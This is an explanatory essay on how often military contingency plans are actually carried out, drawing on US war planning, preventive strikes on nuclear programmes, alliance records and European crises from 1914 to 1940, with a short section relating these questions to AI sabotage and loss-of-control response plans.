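# Are contingency plans carried out when leaders must decide? The record of military crises and what it means for AI

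## What is a contingency plan, and when has it been carried out?

On 23 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy and his advisers agreed that if anyone shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba, US aircraft would attack the missile site responsible. Four days later a Soviet crew shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, and Kennedy did not order the attack.

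A contingency plan is a plan written in advance for an event that may never happen. Armies have them for invasions, and ministries have them for floods and bank failures. Most name a trigger, the event or finding that should prompt action. Even when the trigger occurs, the plan may not be carried out, because the person who must then decide often did not write it and may never have read it. The fullest evidence on what leaders do at that point comes from military history, where archives often hold both the plan and the record of the decision.

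According to *US Joint War Planning for Twentieth-Century Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Erslev, 2020), "war plan" was the common American term for these documents until the end of the Second World War. "Contingency plan" spread afterwards, and officers used the two terms interchangeably for the rest of the century. The newer term is broader because it also covers plans for disasters and evacuations.

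### How a military plan comes into being

The American planning system is a good model because it is unusually open to outsiders. Its central manual is Joint Publication 5-0, part of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* ("joint" means that more than one armed service takes part). The 2017 edition, as quoted by Erslev, defines contingency plans as branches of campaign plans, written for "potential threats, catastrophic events, and contingent missions without a crisis at-hand". A campaign plan covers what a command does from day to day to keep a rival in check, such as exercises and work with allies, and a contingency plan is for use if that fails. Joint doctrine is still the authoritative source for planners, according to the US Army War College's *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026), but it does not bind them. Since January 2019 the Joint Chiefs have described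 it as official advice and placed the commander's judgment above it.

Planning starts with guidance from political leaders about which contingencies matter. Today planners receive this guidance in two documents. The Secretary of Defense issues the first, the Contingency Planning Guidance, with the President's approval. The second is the Joint Strategic Campaign Plan, a five-year plan in which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs assigns planning tasks to the combatant commands, the regional and functional headquarters that now write most contingency plans. In the past, planners often received little guidance. Erslev writes that Franklin Roosevelt valued his officers' work and did not discourage it, but he often gave no specific reply, and Army and Navy planners made educated guesses about what national policy would be in a future war.

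Planners make assumptions when they lack guidance or facts. Those who worked on War Plan Orange, the long-running American plan for war with Japan, expected Japan to take the Philippines quickly. Until the 1938 version, they also assumed that the United States would have no large military commitment elsewhere. They had little policy guidance on how much the islands mattered to the US government, although both the Army and the Navy knew that their existing forces could not hold the islands for long.

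Planners can rely on badly wrong assumptions without knowing it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012) reports that the first joint American plan for war with the Soviet Union, in 1946, called for 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet urban centres. The planners allowed for the loss of up to 35 percent of the bombers, but they had no access to reliable figures on the atomic stockpile, which at the time held nine bombs. Bushwacker, a 1948 plan for an imagined war in 1952, was based on the assumption that the Soviet Union would not yet have an atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

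Once the assumptions are set, the staff draft several courses of action, test each against the enemy's likely responses, often in a war game, and compare them. The commander picks one, and the staff write it up. The course chosen in the Orange plans was to gather the fleet in Hawaii, fight westward across the Pacific, defeat the Japanese fleet and finally blockade Japan. Naval War College students contributed ideas to the interwar plans through their war games.

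In the United States, a combatant command now submits its plan to the Joint Staff for review. The Joint Staff's plans directorate, the J5, assesses the plan before the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Secretary of Defense review and approve it. This practice goes back to 1903, when the Secretaries of War and the Navy set up the Joint Board, with four officers from each service, to settle differences between Army and Navy plans. Presidents Taft and Wilson made little use of it. After the First World War, the secretaries revived the board and gave it a planning committee with three full-time officers from each service. The Joint Chiefs took over in 1942, and from the late 1950s the commands in the field gradually took on most of the drafting.

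Reviewers may approve a plan despite having objections to it. The Joint Chiefs approved Halfmoon, another 1948 plan for war with the Soviet Union, even though they objected that it covered only the first year of fighting. They never formally approved its predecessor, Pincher, but agreed to use it for planning.

An approved plan is kept at the headquarters that would have to execute it. It becomes outdated as forces and allies change, and sometimes the money it depends on never arrives. In the 1920s the US Army had an emergency mobilisation plan, Special Plan Blue, based on a 1920 law that authorised a regular army of 296,000 men. By 1927 the army had about 133,000, and some of the units that the mobilisation depended on existed only on paper. Erslev judges that the Army could not have executed the plan even if a president had ordered it. Revision is meant to catch such problems. The J5 now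 keeps a master planning calendar and assesses plans with the commands, and the Joint Staff review the Joint Strategic Campaign Plan every two years.

An operation begins only after the President or the Secretary of Defense approves it and the Chairman sends the command an execute order, which may differ from the stored plan in its forces, timing or targets. Approval was especially uncertain for the early atomic plans. Until September 1948 the planners did not know whether President Truman would authorise the use of atomic bombs at all. That month's policy paper, NSC 30, directed the services to be ready to use them but reserved the decision to the president. The services therefore had an approved plan for atomic war without a decision on whether to fight one.

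Before a crisis, leaders can close part of this gap through pre-delegation, which means authorizing subordinates to act under stated conditions. The leader may then not need to decide again when those conditions arise.

### Full plans, concept plans and options drafted in a crisis

Two plans with equally firm titles can differ greatly in how much work has gone into them. US planners use four levels of detail, and the US Army War College's *Contingency Plans* briefly defines the lower ones. At the first level, the commander's estimate, the staff produce several courses of action, perhaps only as a briefing or a memorandum. The second level, the base plan, adds a concept of operations, the major forces and a rough timeline, normally without annexes or a deployment schedule. The third, the concept plan or CONPLAN, is an abbreviated operation plan that may need considerable expansion or alteration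 before a command can use it. Only the fourth, the operation plan or OPLAN, includes all the annexes and a detailed schedule of which units move and when.

The early Cold War plans show the same range, although they predate these labels. Pincher named the Moscow and Caucasus regions as the most critical targets but gave no detailed target analysis because the necessary intelligence did not exist. Trojan, an expanded version of Halfmoon completed in early 1949, had a targeting annex that listed 70 industrial centres and assigned them 133 atomic bombs, including eight for Moscow and seven for Leningrad. It scheduled the first strike, with 25 bombs, for the ninth day of the war.

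A command can begin to execute an operation plan soon after the order if its forces are where the planners expected them to be. Somebody has to finish a concept plan first, and they will almost certainly change it because they know things about the actual crisis that the original planners did not.

An option drafted during the crisis is not a contingency plan. The staff may follow the same steps in hours or days, but they write it for an event already under way and for a leader who is waiting for it. A leader's decision to order it is therefore not evidence about whether leaders follow plans made in advance. If a stored plan covered the same event and the leader chose the new option instead, the leader declined the stored plan, however forceful the new option was.

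It can be hard to tell whether a plan was carried out, because staffs under pressure rework old plans. A reasonable test is whether the main action stayed the same. If the plan was to blockade a country and the leader ordered a blockade with fewer ships, the plan was carried out in altered form. A leader who instead sent a diplomatic protest declined the plan.

### What can become of a plan

Five outcomes cover nearly all cases. A plan was "carried out" if a leader ordered it after its trigger occurred and the action began, whether or not the action succeeded.

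| Outcome | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out as written | The trigger occurred, and the leader ordered the plan with little or no change | In December 1989, after Panamanian soldiers killed a US officer, President George H. W. Bush ordered an invasion of Panama that his commanders had already planned and rehearsed |
| Carried out in altered form | The trigger occurred, and the leader ordered the plan with substantial changes | After Pearl Harbor the United States fought Japan broadly along the lines of War Plan Orange, but with a second war to fight in Europe |
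| Declined | The trigger occurred, and the leader did nothing or did something else | Kennedy withheld the agreed attack after the loss of the U-2 |
| Never triggered | The event did not happen, so no leader had to decide | The Soviet invasion of Western Europe for which planners wrote Halfmoon never came |
| Overtaken | Events removed the plan's purpose before a decision | In spring 1941 Roosevelt had forces prepare to occupy the Azores ahead of Germany, but Germany turned against the Soviet Union and the danger receded |

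The category of plans carried out in altered form is broad. Army and Navy officers wrote the Rainbow plans between 1939 and 1941 for a war against several enemies, and Erslev credits them with providing a solid basis for the campaigns that followed. In this sense planning shaped the war, even though nobody followed the plans exactly. Counting only plans carried out exactly would miss this influence, but counting every resemblance would make nearly all plans look successful.

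The plans that tell the least about leaders are also the most numerous. In the 1920s and 1930s American planners gave each possible enemy a colour. Erslev counts twenty-two plans for individual nations, among them Red for Great Britain, Crimson for Canada and Emerald for Ireland, and one more, White, for insurrection at home. Most of them never met their trigger. Anyone who divided the colour plans that went into effect by all the colour plans would get a small number, and it would mostly reflect the fact that Britain, Canada and Ireland did not go to war with the United States. Presidents did not reject those plans, because no occasion for using them arose. (Nor were they a waste of time, on Erslev's account: the officers who wrote them got practice in thinking about war on a global scale.)

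A rate of execution should therefore include only plans whose trigger occurred and that a leader then decided to carry out or decline. This excludes plans that were never triggered and plans overtaken by events. The case for excluding overtaken plans is weaker, because a leader who delays until the problem goes away may have declined the plan without announcing it.

In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin, causing serious fear of war. American planners had a plan, Halfmoon, for a Soviet invasion of Europe. Truman did not use it, but this does not count as declining a plan, because no invasion took place.

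A plan may also go untriggered because it deterred the rival. The planners behind Halfmoon and Trojan wrote that the United States could not allow "the slightest doubt" in Soviet minds about its willingness to use the bomb, because the Kremlin might then miscalculate and start a war. When a plan deters a rival, it remains unknown whether the leader would have given the order. Rivals who firmly expect a plan to be carried out have an incentive to avoid triggering it, so the plans that are triggered may more often be ones that rivals doubted, perhaps with good reason. How leaders behaved in those cases is the best evidence available, but those cases are not a random sample of all contingency plans.

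Some triggers are also easier to recognise than others. Leaders can easily tell when an aircraft has been lost, but they have to judge whether another state is close to a dangerous capability, usually from incomplete intelligence. A leader who does not want to act can decide that the evidence is not good enough yet. Someone reading the file decades later may struggle to tell whether the leader declined to carry out the plan or the conditions for using it were never met.

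### Plans for artificial intelligence

Governments, companies and researchers have written or proposed contingency plans for AI. The question of whether leaders would carry them out is especially pressing for two kinds. The first is a plan to stop a rival state's AI programme, by sabotage or attack, before it produces artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. One proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening such sabotage. The second is a plan for responding to a dangerous AI incident, at worst a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. An intelligence finding about secret work in another country would probably trigger the first kind of plan. The trigger for the second might be something that engineers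 notice inside a company, and the people who have to decide what it means may be the ones who built the system.

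## How often are contingency plans carried out?

Nobody appears to have published a general count, for the United States or any other country, of how many contingency plans were written and how many were carried out. The closest thing to a list is Erslev's table of the American colour plans, which gives each colour and the country it stood for, but not which plans the staffs finished or which ones a president ordered carried out. Even the number of plans is unclear, because Blue stood for the United States itself and China had two colours, Yellow for the country and Violet for an intervention there.

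Even if the files were open, the execution rate would be hard to calculate because it is hard to say what counts as one plan. Gleckler's *Why War Plans, Really?* (2015) explains that US commands write and review their plans on a two-year cycle so that each plan relies only on forces available at the time. Suppose a command writes ten versions of a plan over twenty years and a president orders the tenth. The execution rate is one in one or one in ten, depending on whether each revision counts as a new plan. Gleckler, a US Army officer, also complains that officials use war plans to defend spending on future forces and then resist changing the plans. Some plans may therefore be kept for reasons that have little to do with whether anyone would order them.

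Plans that staffs alter before use are also hard to count. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld described such changes as routine in remarks carried by the US military's media service DVIDS, and the U.S. Marine Corps acknowledges in its planning doctrine that few plans are ever carried out exactly as envisioned. A count of plans carried out exactly as written would therefore be close to zero.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

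The nearest systematic evidence covers decisions about whether to launch a preventive strike on another state's nuclear facilities. A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began collecting cases in 2007, after Israel bombed a reactor in Syria. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) describes how they assembled all the instances since 1941 in which a state struck nuclear facilities, along with all the known instances in which a state seriously considered a strike but held off.

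The main study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, covers 1941 to 2000 and includes only targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons. An attack counts if a state authorised force against facilities related to a nuclear weapons programme with the aim of delaying the bomb. In an earlier working paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) called their work the first large statistical analysis of when states use force to control proliferation.

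This dataset is unusually valuable because it includes cases of restraint, which are needed to calculate how often leaders who consider an attack go ahead with it. *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye* (Horschig, 2024) describes a dataset that covers a longer period, up to 2023, and more kinds of action, including assassinations, sabotage and cyber attacks. However, it contains only attacks that took place, so it can't show how often leaders decide against one.

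### Working out a rate

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* recounts each case and continues past 2000. We can estimate a rough rate from this account if we define an episode as one attacker or coalition and one target in one war or dispute.

Eight episodes ended in an attack on a state without nuclear weapons. The Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway between 1942 and 1944. Iran struck Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1980, and Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr starting in 1984. The United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites during the 1991 Gulf War, fired missiles at one in 1993, and struck again with Britain in 1998. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

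In seven episodes a state seriously considered an attack but did not carry it out: the United States against China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994, Egypt against Israel in 1967, the Soviet Union against South Africa in the 1970s, India against Pakistan in the 1980s, Pakistan against India in 1984, and South Korea against North Korea in 1991. The dispute over Iran was unresolved when Fuhrmann wrote, so it belongs in neither group.

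| Episodes counted | Attacked | Held off | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 7 | 53% |
| Without the four attacks made during an existing war | 4 | 7 | 36% |
| Also without the US strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 | 2 | 7 | 22% |

The wartime attacks deserve less weight than a simple count would give them, because the leaders had already decided to fight and a nuclear site was just another target. Iranian pilots attacked Osiraq on the way home from another raid, and Iraq bombed Bushehr as part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets. Neither attack is strong evidence of whether a leader at peace would start hostilities to stop a weapons programme. All seven cases of restraint arose outside a war between the two states, though Egypt's came in the crisis that led to the Six-Day War.

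The 1993 and 1998 strikes are harder to classify. Fuhrmann includes them, but in their 2012 article Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two peacetime strikes since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. Perhaps they regard the American strikes as a continuation of the Gulf War. The 1993 strike might also fall outside their definition, because Washington meant it to punish Iraq for obstructing UN inspectors. The bottom row seems the fairest measure of whether leaders carry out preventive plans in peacetime, and it fits the view of Harvard's Belfer Center that states have often considered such attacks but rarely carry them out.

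Two attacks in nine episodes is very little to go on. If the nine were a random sample, which they are not, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 6 to 55 percent. Small choices also move the figure:

- Ending in 2000, as the dataset does, removes the Syrian raid and leaves one attack in eight episodes, or 13 percent.
- India considered striking in 1982, in 1984 and again in 1986–87. Counting those as three refusals gives two attacks in eleven, or 18 percent.
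- Including targets that already had nuclear weapons adds three cases of restraint and no peacetime attack, which gives two in twelve, or 17 percent.
- Israel and the United States both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Adding two attacks gives four in eleven, or 36 percent, although on that approach their earlier decisions to hold off should arguably count as well.

Counting raids instead of episodes, however, raises the rate. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on non-nuclear states, because the Allies and Iraq each attacked the same target several times. If India's three refusals are also counted separately, there were at least 13 attacks and nine refusals, a rate of at least 59 percent. Most of the increase comes from wartime commanders repeating a decision they had already made.

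### What predicted an attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps found in their 2010 study that three things made a state more likely to attack a nuclear programme or consider doing so: earlier violent conflict with the target, a highly autocratic government in the target state, and foreign policy interests that diverged from its own. They interpret all three as signs of how threatening a nuclear-armed target would seem. They found very little support for other explanations, and the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not appear to hold states back.

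This is an odd result to set beside the case histories. Fuhrmann himself writes that US officials refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because they thought the military costs too high, and that Indian officials feared condemnation. He also quotes George W. Bush, who declined Israel's request to bomb the Syrian reactor in 2007 because he expected "severe blowback". (That refusal is missing from Fuhrmann's list of near-attacks. With it, the bottom row of the table becomes two in ten.)

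Leaders may exaggerate such worries afterwards to explain a decision they made for other reasons. But the study's question is also about when states "attack or consider attacking", which are different steps. A factor that makes a leader consider an attack may not affect what the leader then decides. For example, in six of the seven episodes of restraint, the two states had already fought each other, in Korea, South Asia or the Middle East. The exception was the Soviet Union and South Africa. Prior conflict helps explain why these governments discussed an attack, but it does little to explain why they decided against one.

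The target's form of government may matter more at the second step. Every non-nuclear state that was attacked was undemocratic, while two of the states that were not attacked, Israel in 1967 and India in 1984, were democracies. There are too few cases for much confidence.

Feasibility is another possible explanation. In Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, Israel could set the whole programme back by destroying one main facility. Fuhrmann thought Iran's programme would be much harder to stop because it had at least half a dozen important sites. But he adds that many of these practical considerations were statistically insignificant in his study with Kreps.

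In January 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their findings to Iran and judged an attack less likely than press coverage implied, because Iran's facilities were spread out and it had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. The attack came thirteen years later, after Iran and Israel had exchanged direct fire in 2024, which partly fits their prediction about prior conflict. The case also shows that restraint can be temporary. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that cannot get a deal, watches its rival's programme and waits to attack until the bomb seems imminent, so that for years its leader looks the same as one who has refused to attack.

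### Two substitutes: threats and alliances

Larger datasets cover decisions that resemble the choice to carry out a plan. One is on compellent threats, in which one state demands that another change something and threatens force if it refuses. If the target refuses, the threatening state has to choose between attacking and backing down, much as a leader has to choose whether to carry out a plan when its trigger occurs.

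Todd Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) contains 210 such threats. Targets complied with about 41 percent of them, leaving roughly 120 that failed, more than ten times the number of decisions in the peacetime nuclear list. The compliance rate doesn't show how many challengers attacked after their threats failed, so the other 59 percent can't be counted as either bluffs or wars. The best-known finding from these data, which Fuhrmann cites to show that nuclear-armed states are no better than others at blackmail, doesn't measure that either.

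Even a proper count of what the challengers did after their threats were refused would be an imperfect guide to how often contingency plans are carried out. Leaders lose face by backing down from a public threat but may lose nothing by ignoring a secret plan, so follow-through should be higher for refused threats, other things being equal. But some challengers never meant to fight and had no plan ready, which would lower the rate for threats.

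Alliances are closer to plans in form, since a treaty states in advance what a government will do if a certain kind of war breaks out. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) compared what states did in war with the specific terms they had signed, and found that allies honoured their commitments about 75 percent of the time between 1816 and 1944. *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the period to 2003 and found a rate of about 50 percent overall, 66 percent before 1945 and 22 percent afterwards. Defence pacts, in which states promise to help an ally under attack, were honoured 41 percent of the time over the whole period.

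The post-1945 figure happens to match the 22 percent in the table above, but the match is not evidence that the two rates are related. An alliance is a public promise to another government, and breaking it damages a state's reputation. It may also oblige a leader to fight for someone else's interests, which a national war plan usually does not. The first difference should make leaders more likely to honor an alliance than to follow a plan, and the second should make them less likely to, so alliance reliability does not set an upper or lower limit on how often leaders follow plans. The alliance record does show that leaders often fail to do what their governments wrote down, even when others are relying on it.

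Alliances also deter attacks, so the ones tested by war are disproportionately those whose commitments were in doubt. The strongest alliances of the Cold War were hardly ever tested. The fall after 1945 in the share of alliances honored may reflect this as much as any decline in good faith.

### What the record leaves out

Fuhrmann and Kreps could include only the known cases of serious consideration, and any unknown cases would lower the rate because they would be decisions not to attack. A bombed reactor is hard to hide for long, but a decision not to bomb one may leave only a memorandum in a closed archive, or no record at all if the leader settled the matter in conversation. If as many refusals remain secret as have come to light, the rate in the bottom row of the table falls from two in nine to two in sixteen, or about 13 percent.

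Secrecy hides actions as well as refusals. Horschig finds that attackers have used assassination more often than any other means of interfering with a nuclear programme, including airstrikes, and that few countries openly admit to such operations. A leader who turned down an air raid may have approved sabotage the same week, but would still look restrained in a dataset of strikes on facilities. Whether that leader declined the plan depends on what the plan was, which outsiders seldom know. For open military attacks, unrecorded refusals probably outnumber unrecorded attacks, but there is no good basis for guessing whether the same is true of covert action.

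More basically, considering an attack is different from having a plan for one. Fuhrmann reports that Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's main nuclear facility, and that Indira Gandhi approved plans for a strike on Pakistan before India called it off at the last minute. He also reports that the Soviet Union asked Washington for help against South Africa and got no encouragement, but that was a diplomatic approach, and there may have been no plan behind it. If only Egypt and India belong among the refusals, the peacetime rate rises to two in four. The other governments may well have had plans that his short account does not mention, so 50 percent is probably too high, but it shows how much the rate depends on whether attacks that were only considered are counted.

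Bennett identifies twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously contemplated using them or "might have considered" it. This count is also imprecise, because "might have considered" could cover a great deal.

Doubt about whether a trigger occurred also raises the apparent rate of execution. A leader who attacks nearly always declares that the danger had become real, so the attack is counted. If a leader refuses to attack, citing weak evidence, the case may be excluded because the plan seems never to have been triggered. Later evidence may not correct this error. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper among the Pentagon's released records, points out that heading off a threat may destroy the evidence that there was one.

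Deterrence distorts the rate in the other direction, because the most credible plans are the least likely to be triggered. Gleckler argues that adversaries of the United States know its planning system well and deliberately act below the thresholds at which a president would declare a crisis. Some governments may also have slowed or abandoned nuclear programmes because they expected an attack. Because such cases are missing from the record, leaders look less willing to act than they are. Nobody can say how many there were, since a government that gave up a weapon out of fear has good reason to offer a different explanation.

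## What became of the war plans of 1905 to 1941?

In August 1914 Germany had only one plan for deploying its army, and it followed that plan even though the Kaiser tried to change it on the day he ordered mobilisation. Seven of the eight German armies were to go west through Belgium and Luxembourg and defeat France. The eighth would hold off Russia, whose forces would take longer to assemble. The General Staff had also maintained a plan for sending the main force against Russia until April 1913, when its chief, Helmuth von Moltke, let it lapse. After that, any war with Russia had to begin with an attack on France.

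Russia began general mobilisation at the end of July. Wilhelm II responded on 1 August by ordering the army and navy made ready "in accordance with the mobilization plans" (German History in Documents and Images, *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*). Soon afterwards a telegram from the German ambassador in London suggested that Britain would keep France out of the war if Germany left France alone. According to HistoryNet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, had made no such offer, and the Germans had misread some vague remarks. Overjoyed, Wilhelm called back Moltke, who was carrying the signed order, and told him to march the whole army east.

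Moltke refused. In HistoryNet's account, he replied that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised" and that an army sent east would arrive as a mob without supplies, because the arrangements had taken a year to make. He had spent ten years preparing for this day, first as assistant to his predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, and then as chief, according to a passage by Barbara Tuchman quoted on the blog Chicago Boyz (2018). Historydraft's *Wrong Information* recounts that Wilhelm gave way on the deployment but insisted that no troops enter Luxembourg until he heard from London. A telegram from King George V then cleared up the misunderstanding, and the Kaiser told Moltke he could do what he wanted.

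Moltke may have overstated the difficulty. Hermann von Staab, a general who had worked in the staff's railway section, argued in a 1925 book that the railways could have moved four of the seven western armies east by the middle of August. Staab was defending his old department, and he had years to work on a problem that Moltke had to answer in an evening. Still, his figures suggest that turning the army round would have been slow and risky, but possible. Wilhelm's main problem was that the staff had stopped updating the eastern plan sixteen months earlier and had no other plan to offer him.

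Tsar Nicholas II had run into the same problem three days before. Austria-Hungary had just gone to war with Serbia, which Russia meant to protect. On 29 July Nicholas approved general mobilisation, but that evening he cancelled it in favour of a partial one aimed only at Austria-Hungary. His generals had no proper plan for a partial mobilisation and warned that it would disrupt the general one if Germany joined the war. The next day he gave way and ordered general mobilisation.

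Historians disagree about how far the German plan of 1914 was Schlieffen's. In a memorandum dated December 1905, Schlieffen described a huge sweep through the Low Countries and around Paris, using more troops than Germany had. After the war, German generals blamed Moltke for spoiling this design and losing the Battle of the Marne. In *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan* (2002), the former US Army officer Terence Zuber argued that the generals had made this story up. He held that Schlieffen wrote the memorandum to argue for a bigger army, and that the real plans were for counter-attacks nearer the frontier. Robert Foley, one of his critics, sees more continuity. According to the summary of his view in Military History Online's *The Schlieffen Plan and a Two-Front War*, Schlieffen was already moving towards envelopment in his deployment plan for 1899 and took the idea to its limit in the memorandum.

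Annika Mombauer, another critic, thinks the quarrel changes little in what is known about the origins of the war, according to CT in World War 1's *The Schlieffen Plan, part 3*. But it does affect how the case should be classified. The Germans carried out an altered version of the memorandum's plan, since Moltke had dropped the march through the Netherlands and strengthened the left wing. But the army closely followed the plan on file in August 1914, Moltke's own deployment plan for that year, through the opening moves.

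### The Rhineland, March 1936

The peace treaty of 1919 barred German troops from the Rhineland, the region between the French border and a line east of the Rhine. Britain and Italy guaranteed the arrangement in the Locarno treaty of 1925. Hitler sent soldiers into the Rhineland on 7 March 1936.

In January the French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, was already convinced that Germany would reoccupy the Rhineland, and the cabinet pressed the army to study a response. A month later the army still had no plan, according to Watt's *The Reoccupation of the Rhineland*. General Maurice Gamelin, the chief of staff, had instead emphasised the cost of calling up reservists and mobilising industry.

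When the ministers met on the morning of 7 March, they could choose between two kinds of mobilisation. The smaller was the *couverture*, or covering force, which Parker's *The First Capitulation* (1956) describes as the last stage of readiness before general mobilisation. It would have put about 750,000 men under arms. Georges Mandel, the most forceful of the ministers, demanded immediate mobilisation, but the service chiefs discouraged any action. That evening the air force and navy representatives said they could do nothing without general mobilisation, which everyone seemed to agree would be an economic disaster. Gamelin said the *couverture* was possible. The ministers authorised preliminary measures but did not decide to use force.

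The generals had nothing smaller to propose because the French peacetime army existed largely to train conscripts and to provide a framework for reservists in wartime. Its covering troops, the *couverture*, were meant to protect the frontier while the rest assembled, and using them to attack would have made a later general mobilisation harder. The generals also overestimated the enemy. French intelligence arrived at 265,000 men by counting members of every Nazi organisation in the Rhineland. The true figure, including armed police, was about 35,000. This mistake does not fully explain their caution, because the *couverture* would have outnumbered even 265,000 men by nearly three to one. Watt thinks the army had probably given up on the Rhineland by 1929, when France began the Maginot fortifications on its own side of the border.

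On 8 March the cabinet decided to take the matter to the League of Nations. Louis Maurin, the war minister, reportedly said that mobilising would hurt morale because everyone could see that France was not going to act. Two days later Gamelin did outline an operation. French troops would enter the Saarland, and if the Germans resisted he would ask Belgium to let the army through to the Rhineland plain. The foreign ministry objected that France would look like the aggressor unless it had the backing of the League or the other Locarno powers. But Britain wanted negotiations, and the French ministers again left their meeting without a decision.

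Parker concludes that a large attack using the covering force "would therefore have promised success". He accepts that it would have complicated general mobilisation afterwards but thinks this would not have mattered. Germany had some 800,000 soldiers in the autumn of 1935, many of them poorly trained, and no trained reserves. Parker also cites General Alfred Jodl, who testified at Nuremberg that the French covering army alone "could have blown us to pieces". Jodl had reason to make the German force sound weak, because he was on trial for his life and was arguing that the occupation had not been aggressive, but he was about right on the numbers. The U.S. Naval Institute (1955) likewise reports that only three battalions crossed to the west bank, and that the German command kept its men out of a strip about eight miles wide along the French and Belgian borders.

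It is less certain that the Germans would have left without resisting. Watt writes that the troops had instructions to withdraw if France acted, but other historians, including Gerhard Weinberg, have said the orders called for a fighting withdrawal. About a week into the crisis, the German war minister, Werner von Blomberg, lost his nerve and wanted to pull the garrisons out of Aachen, Trier and Saarbrücken, but Hitler ignored him.

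Historians also disagree about how much the civilians were to blame. Watt contrasts warlike ministers with pacifist generals, and says Flandin urged the cabinet to act until the service ministers' cynicism silenced him. Parker quotes the politician Jean Zay, who said that a French cabinet never decided anything unless the responsible minister proposed it, and that Flandin "proposed nothing". Parker thinks the prime minister, Albert Sarraut, could probably have secured a firm decision with a bolder foreign minister than Flandin. Both accounts may be partly right, since Flandin could have argued for action without ever putting a definite proposal to a vote.

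Many later writers have treated the affair as the last easy chance to stop Hitler, a view that Winston Churchill encouraged in his memoirs, as New America's *Remembering the Rhineland* (2016) notes. German History in Documents and Images' *Wehrmacht Units Occupy the Demilitarized Rhineland Zone* holds that French troops could quickly have halted the move. RealClearHistory's *Reflecting on the Rhineland Crisis* (2026) calls this hindsight and argues that protest without military action was a real option for the people who had to choose. That is a fair defence of their judgement, but they still declined to use force when the event they had expected took place. However, they had little in the way of a plan to carry out, partly because the generals had not wanted to write one.

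### Czechoslovakia, 1938

France had promised to help Czechoslovakia if Germany attacked it. In March 1938 Gamelin told ministers that France could help only indirectly, by mobilising and tying down German troops in the west, where any attack would run into fortifications. Over the summer the Germans prepared Case Green, a plan for an invasion of Czechoslovakia that Hitler wanted ready by 1 October.

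Neither plan was carried out. Britain and France pressed the Czechoslovak government to give up its German-speaking border areas, and on 30 September they agreed the transfer with Hitler and Mussolini at Munich. German troops marched in the next day without a fight. Strictly, events overtook the French commitment, because the attack that would have triggered it never came. But French leaders had worked hard to prevent that attack, at their ally's expense, so it would be reasonable to say that they declined in advance to honour the commitment.

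### From Poland to the fall of France

In March 1939 Hitler broke the Munich agreement and occupied Prague, which RealClearHistory describes as the real turning point in British and French opinion. Within weeks both governments pledged to defend Poland. In May Gamelin promised the Poles an offensive with the bulk of his army, starting about fifteen days after mobilisation. Germany invaded on 1 September. The French did attack, but the offensive fell far short of Gamelin's promise. They advanced only a few miles into the Saar, stopped before the main German defences and later withdrew.

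During the quiet winter that followed, Allied staffs looked for ways to hurt Germany without attacking it directly, such as bombing the Soviet oilfields around Baku, in the Caucasus. The Soviet Union was supplying Germany with oil under the pact of August 1939, and in January 1940 Édouard Daladier, now prime minister, asked his commanders to study how to cut it off. British and French bombers would fly from Iraq and Syria. The British called their part Operation Pike. A British aircraft photographed Baku at the end of March and Batumi, the oil port on the Black Sea, a few days later. The air forces did not expect to be ready before the summer, and neither government had given the order when Germany attacked in the west on 10 May. British staffs took up the idea again in the spring of 1941, but in June Germany invaded the Soviet Union, which then became Britain's ally.

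Events clearly overtook Pike, so it is hard to infer from it what the leaders would have done. They let the preparations go a long way, but preparing carried little risk, whereas an order to bomb Baku would probably have meant war with a second great power.

The British plan for Norway, R 4, came much closer to being used. On 8 April 1940 the Royal Navy laid mines in Norwegian waters to stop ships carrying iron ore to Germany. The British expected Germany to react, and R 4 called for landing troops at Narvik, Trondheim, Bergen and Stavanger as soon as the Germans invaded Norway or clearly meant to. Soldiers were already aboard cruisers in Scotland. But German warships were also on their way to invade, and when the Admiralty learned of them, it took this to be the start of a naval battle. It ordered the soldiers ashore, without some of their equipment, so that the cruisers could join the fleet.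 By the end of 9 April the Germans held all four ports.

The Admiralty set R 4 aside just as the event meant to trigger it was happening. The people who controlled the ships misread that event and had a more attractive use for the ships. The plan is usually counted as overtaken by events, because its purpose was to reach the Norwegian ports before the Germans, but it failed because of this decision. Allied troops landed in Norway later that month, in an improvised campaign against Germans who had already dug in.

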